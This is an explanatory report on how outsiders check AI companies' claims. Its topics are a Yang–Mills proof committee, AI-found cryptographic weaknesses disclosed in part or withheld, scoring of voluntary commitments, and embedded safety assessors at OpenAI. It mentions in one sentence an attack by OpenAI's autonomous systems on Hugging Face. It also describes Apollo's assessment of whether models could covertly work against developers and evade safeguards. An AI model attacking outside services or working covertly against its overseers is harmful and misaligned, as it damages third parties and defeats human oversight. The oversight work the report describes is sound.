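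On 25 November the committee released everything it still had, though it had not changed its mind about holds. It did so because it believed that the people who apply such a policy should not also set it. It wanted physicists to decide the matter in an open discussion, preferably under a professional society, and said that until then it would not delay releases.

This is a better position than either side had at the beginning of the month. A group that both writes the rule and applies it can always decide that the current case needs a little longer. If the members had kept holding files until the discussion took place, the files could have stayed private for many months, because learned societies can take that long to agree on a policy.

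AGMAI had asked laboratories in September to release significant results responsibly and "as soon as possible". It set no number of days, so the committee could claim to be following the request by citing the word "responsibly", while its critics could cite the call for speed. A fixed hold would remove some of that vagueness. If physicists agreed on 14 days, for example, anyone could see on the fifteenth whether a group had kept to it. But the committee proposed only a "short, fixed period" and gave no figure, so its proposal is not yet any more testable than AGMAI's phrase.

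The committee was also not responsible for the whole delay. OpenAI dates the first version of the proof to September, at least 26 days before the announcement. OpenAI spent part of that time finishing the Lean proof, which AGMAI would have considered worthwhile unless it caused unacceptable delays. The first files were released 15 days after the announcement.

### The files released as unassessed

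The release of 25 November put the remaining Lean and written proofs into repositories the committee runs. This met one of AGMAI's requests better than OpenAI's release of 6 October did, because no AI laboratory controls them. The committee, which planned to assess the proofs later, marked every item as unassessed, listed the problems it knew about and wrote that the release was not an endorsement.

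The label was necessary because OpenAI had claimed much more than the committee had accepted. The committee's verdict covered only the pure theory, without quarks, but the heading of OpenAI's October announcement included the phrase "completions of the Standard Model".

The same day, the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a critic who had been looking through the material. OpenAI had claimed that part of it rigorously proves the existence of a unified theory that completes the Standard Model. The critic called this description "simply fraudulent" and the whole exercise a publicity stunt.

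The technical complaint is easier to assess than the accusation. OpenAI's construction uses the group SU(5), which is large enough to contain the groups behind all three forces in the Standard Model. In a unified theory of this type, a single force at very high energies splits into those three when a symmetry breaks. A further break, involving the Higgs field, separates electromagnetism from the weak force. The critic says the construction has no Higgs field and neither kind of symmetry breaking, and therefore has nothing to do with the Standard Model.

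If that is right, the theorem may still be correct, but it would be about a different theory from the one in the description. The committee had found the same fault, on a smaller scale, in the pure case. DoNews had reported the claim more narrowly, as a unified theory that describes the Standard Model at extremely small distances. Symmetry breaking matters less at such distances, so that part of the objection might not apply to a careful version of the claim. The absence of a Higgs field is harder to defend, because the Standard Model has one at every scale.

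The description was fraudulent only if someone at OpenAI knew it was false, and the files cannot show that anyone did. An enthusiastic employee, or a model asked to summarize the result, could have written the same sentence in good faith.

The speed of the objection is some evidence for the critics of the hold. Less than a day after the files became public, a reader raised a serious question about OpenAI's description. The committee had not yet reached that item and can consider the objection when it does.

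The committee has also offered to consider other people's claims about four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory. It has received several and begun to look at them. The people who submitted them keep control of their own files and can publish them whenever they like, so there is no hold to consider. The members will publish their assessment of anything they decide to review, which should stop them from quietly dropping an unfavourable one, but they can't promise to review every submission. They plan to recruit more experts and organize meetings, first for an enlarged group and eventually for the wider community.

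## Cryptographic weaknesses that developers disclosed in part or withheld

While the Yang–Mills committee was keeping OpenAI's proof private, critics could reasonably say that letting people read it would harm nobody. Other mathematical results could do harm, such as a method for breaking the encryption behind bank logins. A laboratory could post that method with a Lean file and a full bibliography, and some readers would still use it to break into accounts.

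### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers usually handle such findings through a process called coordinated or responsible disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, gives them time to do so, and then publishes the details. Many teams set a deadline in advance. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, a company that could delay publication indefinitely would have little reason to fix the flaw quickly.

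A flaw in the mathematics of an encryption method is harder to handle than a software bug, which a company can fix by updating its own program. The mathematics can't be repaired, so everyone who uses the method has to replace it, which can take years, and no single company is in charge. The finder also has to decide what to reveal in the meantime, because even naming the method would show other people with capable models where to look.

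### The attack on HAWK

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack on HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message came from its stated sender, and was built to resist future quantum computers. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), its designers included researchers at Leiden and at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

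The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it reduces the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. But the designers would have to double the key size to restore the intended security, and HAWK would then lose much of its appeal.

Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using its models. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, worked with the model and mostly advised it on project management.

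Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June, between four and eight weeks before it published. It also consulted academics and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. In July it released a paper with the full technical details and working attack code, and simultaneously notified NIST's public mailing list. The French site Developpez.com reported in *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* that the designers immediately withdrew HAWK from the competition.

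This was an easy case because nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no users to protect. The private notice mainly gave the designers a chance to check the attack for mistakes before it became public. NIST publishes its candidates so that people will try to break them, and Anthropic could publish everything within weeks.

Outsiders could also check the result without trusting Anthropic. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. He contrasted this with the other main result Anthropic announced that day, a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used encryption cipher. The reduced version has seven of the full cipher's ten rounds, but the attack still requires far too much computation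 for anyone to test it by running it. The model took a week to find this attack, and two of Anthropic's researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

Anthropic disclosed some further results only in part. For example, it wrote that the model could recover a key for the LEA cipher, reduced from 24 rounds to 13, in under an hour on a desktop computer. It postponed the details because its staff had not finished studying the attack, not because anyone was in danger. Until Anthropic published them, readers had only its description, as they had only OpenAI's when it announced more than 100 unpublished results in September.

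At the end of its July post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that put real systems at immediate risk. It thought academia, government and industry would all need to help answer the question.

### The joint statement of 5 December

By December, both Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography that people were using. The public first heard about this from the US government. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the companies or the systems. It urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

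Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed", do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

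The companies did not name any algorithms and wrote that they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not say whether both had found the same weaknesses. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but readers cannot check this because the companies did not disclose when the researchers found them. The government knows when it received the reports, but would need the companies' records to know how long the companies waited. The companies may have a good reason for withholding the dates, since a date could help an adversary work out which generation of model was capable of the discovery.

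Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and to finish critical systems earlier. This promise is easier to test than most of the commitments in mathematics because it has a deadline. Anyone who connects to a company's website can see which encryption methods the server offers. But outsiders cannot inspect internal systems, and the companies did not say which systems they consider critical.

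The companies also promised to add safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Customers can test the commercial models by asking for such help, but only the companies can test the internal ones.

### What officials confirmed

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that they had assessed that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. They made this assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", so it is not a fully independent check on the companies' claims. The same day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a significant threat. These positions are compatible, because a weakness that nobody can exploit this year may still be serious for systems that will take ten years to replace.

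The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists at a briefing, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that it concerned algorithms in use, but said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

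Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he referred the questions to the NSA. The centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not explain how the centre had established that it was valid. The centre's mathematicians may have worked through the attack themselves or relied on a US assessment, so the two governments' endorsements may not be independent checks.

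The centre also left its timetable unchanged, with the highest-priority systems due to move by the end of 2030. This suggests it did not consider the discovery an emergency. But Whitehouse said the existing deadlines "aren't optional".

"No immediate threat" could mean that the attack is too expensive for most people, or only that nobody else knows how to do it. Whitehouse's remark about criminals fits an attack that only a well-funded state could afford. If the public's safety depends on secrecy, it could end as soon as somebody else finds the weakness. The companies' own account gives reason to worry about this, because two laboratories found the weakness separately and, as the companies pointed out, laboratories outside the United States also do research.

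#### Confusion with a published result

On 30 November, two days before the government's warning, Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) described a theoretical quantum attack that does not break the current standards. Many people assumed that the warning was about this work. Whitehouse said the two discoveries were "not in the same ballpark", and the companies later wrote that the discoveries were unrelated.

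On 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks this refers only to the published lattice research. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that NIST did not appear to address the withheld findings. If he is right, NIST has not publicly confirmed the companies' claim that the withheld findings leave its standards intact. There is still good indirect evidence for the claim, because the NSA is telling the owners of classified systems to move to post-quantum methods, which it would be very unlikely to do if it thought those methods were broken.

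Outsiders tried to work out what had not been disclosed. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA had told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptographic library, inferred from the list that the discovery might be a way to attack common elliptic-curve methods with ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, heard something similar from a source he considered reliable. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

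The partial disclosure had drawbacks. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. Soghoian feared that panic would lead to a rushed migration that could take important systems offline. But silence would also have been risky, because organizations needed a reason to start replacing their encryption.

### Checkers whom the public cannot check

| | Attack on HAWK | Lattice papers | Withheld weaknesses |
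|---|---|---|---|
| What they affect | A candidate standard that nobody had deployed | The mathematics behind post-quantum standards | Some cryptography in use on the internet |
| What the companies published | A paper and working code | Papers | A statement that the weaknesses exist |
| Who can check the result | Anyone able to run the code | Any cryptographer | Government agencies and people with private access |
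| Public conclusion | Designers withdrew the scheme | Interesting, but no threat to cryptography in use | New and valid, but no immediate threat |

The agencies are probably better qualified than almost anyone else to judge an attack on encryption. The NSA employs many mathematicians, and the British centre can ask questions that the companies would not answer in public. Their private access also lets them ask for company records, which outside experts in the mathematics cases could not ask OpenAI to provide.

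But the public has to take the agencies' conclusion about the withheld weaknesses on trust, because outside experts can't test it. According to Soghoian, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to information if they spoke publicly. The Yang–Mills committee also worked from private files, but it eventually released them, so other experts could test its findings.

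The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American systems. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, it may have been using them, and might prefer that other countries not learn which methods to abandon. This is speculation, and the NSA's call for a faster migration is evidence that it now wants at least American systems to be safe. But because it reviews in private and has its own interest in secrecy, it is a poor judge of how long the secrecy should last.

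### AGMAI's norms and a result that stays secret

#### Stopping the tests

OpenAI had turned down AGMAI's request to stop testing advanced problems on internal models, but it reportedly agreed to a narrower request from the NSA. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources as saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research because the agency asked them to. One source said that Anthropic had been waiting since October.

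The two requests had different aims, since AGMAI objected that other scientists could not use the models, while the NSA worried about what the models might find. But the contrast shows how much a company's response can depend on who is asking. The companies defended the testing in their joint statement, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

The same sources said the NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking, but Soghoian thought the effort would fail because foreign companies would carry on: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." If the rules became binding, the companies' decisions about when to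 publish would no longer be voluntary.

#### A later publication date

AGMAI's call for prompt but responsible release allows delays that protect people. Coordinated disclosure normally ends with publication, but in their statement Anthropic and OpenAI neither promised to publish the details eventually nor named a date or event after which they would. They could, for example, have committed to reviewing the decision publicly every six months.

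A fixed disclosure date is harder to choose for a cryptographic weakness than for a software bug. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Publishing a way to break an old type of encryption could therefore expose messages recorded earlier, even after everyone has switched to a new type. Signatures are different, because forging an old type of signature is useless once no device accepts it. But the NSA also said that some hardware may be impossible to update, so devices that accept the old signatures could remain in use for years.

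#### A record of the method

A company that withholds an attack can still keep the records that AGMAI wanted. Its staff could save the prompts, the full output, the computing cost and the dates now, and publish them with the attack later. They could also publish a hash of the file now to establish its date, in case the two companies ever disagree about who was first.

Reviewers with private access could check some of the other items immediately. If the attack is practical to run, they could give the company a new key and see whether the company can break it. Otherwise, the company could give them a Lean proof, and they could compare the formal theorem with the claim. The public would learn nothing from either test unless the reviewers described what they had done.

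A company could follow AGMAI's norm on failed attempts with little risk by publishing the number of encryption methods its model failed to break. It could not safely name those methods, because readers could then identify the broken ones by elimination.

#### Credit to earlier work

Crediting earlier work is the hardest norm to follow while a result is withheld. An attack on a well-studied method almost certainly builds on published papers, but citing them would point to the method. The company could write the bibliography now and have a specialist with access to the result check it, so that the eventual paper gives proper credit. Until that paper appears, the earlier researchers would not know that the company had used their ideas, so they could not object if it had left them out.

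Someone outside the companies might also find the same weakness during the wait and publish it first. AGMAI would expect the companies to cite that person's paper when they released their own, even if they could prove they had known about the weakness earlier. If the NSA classified the work, some cryptographers from outside the United States might lose the right to read their own research, according to one source for the Reuters report in Geo News.

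## How other voluntary AI commitments have been checked

The people who judged OpenAI's mathematical releases, including AGMAI's members, had no right to inspect the company. Outsiders have tried harder to check AI companies' voluntary promises about safety. Researchers scored companies on their public documents, OpenAI let assessors into its offices, and six companies agreed to hire outside auditors.

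### Scoring companies on what they publish

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to guard their weights, the files that contain a trained model. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

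*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public documents to assess whether companies had kept their eight commitments. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the White House's wording. One was whether a company included its AI systems in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, news stories and outside analyses, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

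Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. The average was 53%. Apple had the lowest score, 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. These scores describe what companies had published by the end of 2024, and some companies have changed a great deal since.

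| Commitment | Average score, 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Help people identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Research the risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
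| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper's abstract gives the weight-security average as 17% and its results section gives it as 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among 11 companies scoring 0% on this commitment, while the charts show it at 100%. Weight security has the lowest average of the eight commitments either way. Readers can trace the inconsistency because Wang and colleagues published every score with its reason and source.

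#### What a 0 or a 1 establishes

A company could score 0 and still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and describing security in detail may weaken it. The researchers may also have missed some documents, since they found that companies often remove pages or bury them several layers deep.

A score of 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is usually based on the company's own description. OpenAI and Microsoft earned points for stating that they kept their model weights in a secure environment, which the researchers could not inspect. Under the same rule, OpenAI's count of the mathematical problems its model had attempted would earn a point even if it was wrong.

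Another problem was how to score companies on promises that did not apply to them. Eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, and they got full marks for labelling the output of such models. But a company that largely did not develop models could score 0 for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment to protect weights made little sense for such companies, and recommend tailoring future commitments to what each company does.

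The scorers also gave credit for any constructive step, because the White House had never defined what would be enough. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter scorer could reasonably have given it a 0.

Some companies had published their own accounts of how they met the commitments, and Wang and colleagues rejected parts of these. Meta claimed it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers quote no reply from either company on these points.

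#### Asking the companies

For a 2024 article in MIT Technology Review, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä questioned the first seven signatories directly, and all but one replied. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, also sent companies a survey. In its answers, OpenAI wrote that the US and UK AI safety institutes and three private organizations had helped test its models, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. This is better evidence than a statement about internal security, because the named testers could contradict it.

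Nobody appears to have rescored the companies on the 2023 commitments. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index published in December 2025, is newer but instead covers how much OpenAI discloses about matters such as its training data.

Scoring from documents takes few resources and can be done independently of the companies. Wang and colleagues worked at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, and their acknowledgements mention a Stanford fellowship but no company funding. They saw no internal records, so they didn't need anyone's permission to publish. A company that scored badly faced some embarrassment but no other penalty.

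The study also could not show whether the promises had changed anything, because a company might have done the same work anyway. The researchers suggested that each company publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what it had done about each part. They praised Anthropic for a web page that set out its commitments beside its actions, though they did not vouch for its contents. OpenAI published no such list for AGMAI's recommendations.

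### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the promise came after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic had already said it would set up a similar programme.

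Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and an evaluator who has access only to the model cannot examine those procedures.

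On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organizations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
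| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

#### Scope, access and disputes

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot. The nonprofit's staff will work in OpenAI's offices, on devices that OpenAI provides. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' raw chains of thought. They can also examine selected internal tests, many transcripts of earlier runs, and OpenAI's documents arguing that its models are safe. In October, by contrast, mathematicians got summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

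Transluce writes that this access is still "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. They will publish what they requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected their conclusions. Readers will therefore know what information was missing, which they usually cannot tell when a company leaves something out.

If the two sides disagree, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take a concern straight to the committee. The committee is independent of the managers who refused a request, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance, and Transluce's terms mention no outside arbitrator.

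#### What employees may tell an assessor

Apollo may publish something it learned by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this condition from Apollo's summary. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs or if OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited the findings.

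Such a rule is sensible in one respect, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it gives the company some control over the most candid evidence an assessor is likely to hear. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so employees cannot easily raise concerns in confidence this way.

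Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

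OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff made critics more suspicious. The company fired three of them in October, and they later said they worried that it was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

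#### Money and conflicts of interest

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the workspace. OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. The programme's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods normally make people wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses, because someone hoping for a job at OpenAI may hesitate to criticize it.

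Goodfire, which specializes in analysing the internal workings of models, has a closer relationship with OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. That work could well make the models safer, but it is less useful to outsiders who want to know whether OpenAI kept a promise.

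#### What the assessors may publish

About two months before the pilots began, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported seven principles that OpenAI had set out for outside assessors in September. One was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before anyone published them. This delay resembles the disclosure period that security researchers give software companies.

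Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the text first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms allow similar requests, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce and Apollo can both say publicly if redactions affected their conclusions.

Under a stricter restriction, Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will include them in the unredacted report it gives the Safety and Security Committee. An assessor working under these terms could not have told the public how many problems the model behind the 6 October release had failed on, even after seeing the logs.

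The terms Transluce has published do not require OpenAI to do anything in response to a bad finding. The committee might press OpenAI to act, and a critical report would embarrass the company.

#### The argument over Apollo's scope

The first serious disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

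In November, OpenAI had written that for the first stage Apollo would get "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with training data and monitoring records. The plural "models" is hard to reconcile with Meinke's account. But "selected" leaves open how many and who selects them, so OpenAI could narrow the assessment considerably without contradicting its announcement. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to see the agreement and a list of what Apollo had received.

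EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. Apollo had already said that the terms fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

Outsiders know about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on being free to talk about it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot. Without that right, an assessor might have had to either resign or publish a report that looked more thorough than it was.

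OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the accord but clearly fall short of that promise.

### Auditors under the White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed that accord on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

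The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Board reviews also have a January date, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

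The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can usefully start by learning how a company works, but cannot report that its controls meet a minimum standard until that standard exists. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI will probably end before it does.

Anyone can check whether a company met the December deadline by asking it to name its auditor, but the answer would show only that it had hired one. That auditor could be a large team with access to everything, or two consultants who read whatever documents the company sends them.

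Each company hires its own auditor, so it presumably chooses and pays the firm. Companies also hire the auditors of their accounts, but the law requires listed companies to have those audits, and an auditor who signs off false accounts can be fined or barred from the profession. An AI company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions might hire a different auditor.

The White House does not appear to have said which internal records the auditors will see, or whether they may publish what they find. If the auditors report only to the companies' boards, outsiders will again depend on the companies' own accounts, though the boards will know more. Apollo's right to complain publicly about its access would be a useful term to copy.

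A company faces no penalty if it misses a deadline or if its auditor finds a problem. In October, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's firing of safety staff showed why this was dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and an auditor may depend on whistleblowers to learn which records to ask for.

The administration was also considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even without formal penalties, the administration has some influence over the companies. SpaceX depends on government contracts and Nvidia on export licences, and three of the six companies reportedly paused their cryptography research because the NSA asked them to.
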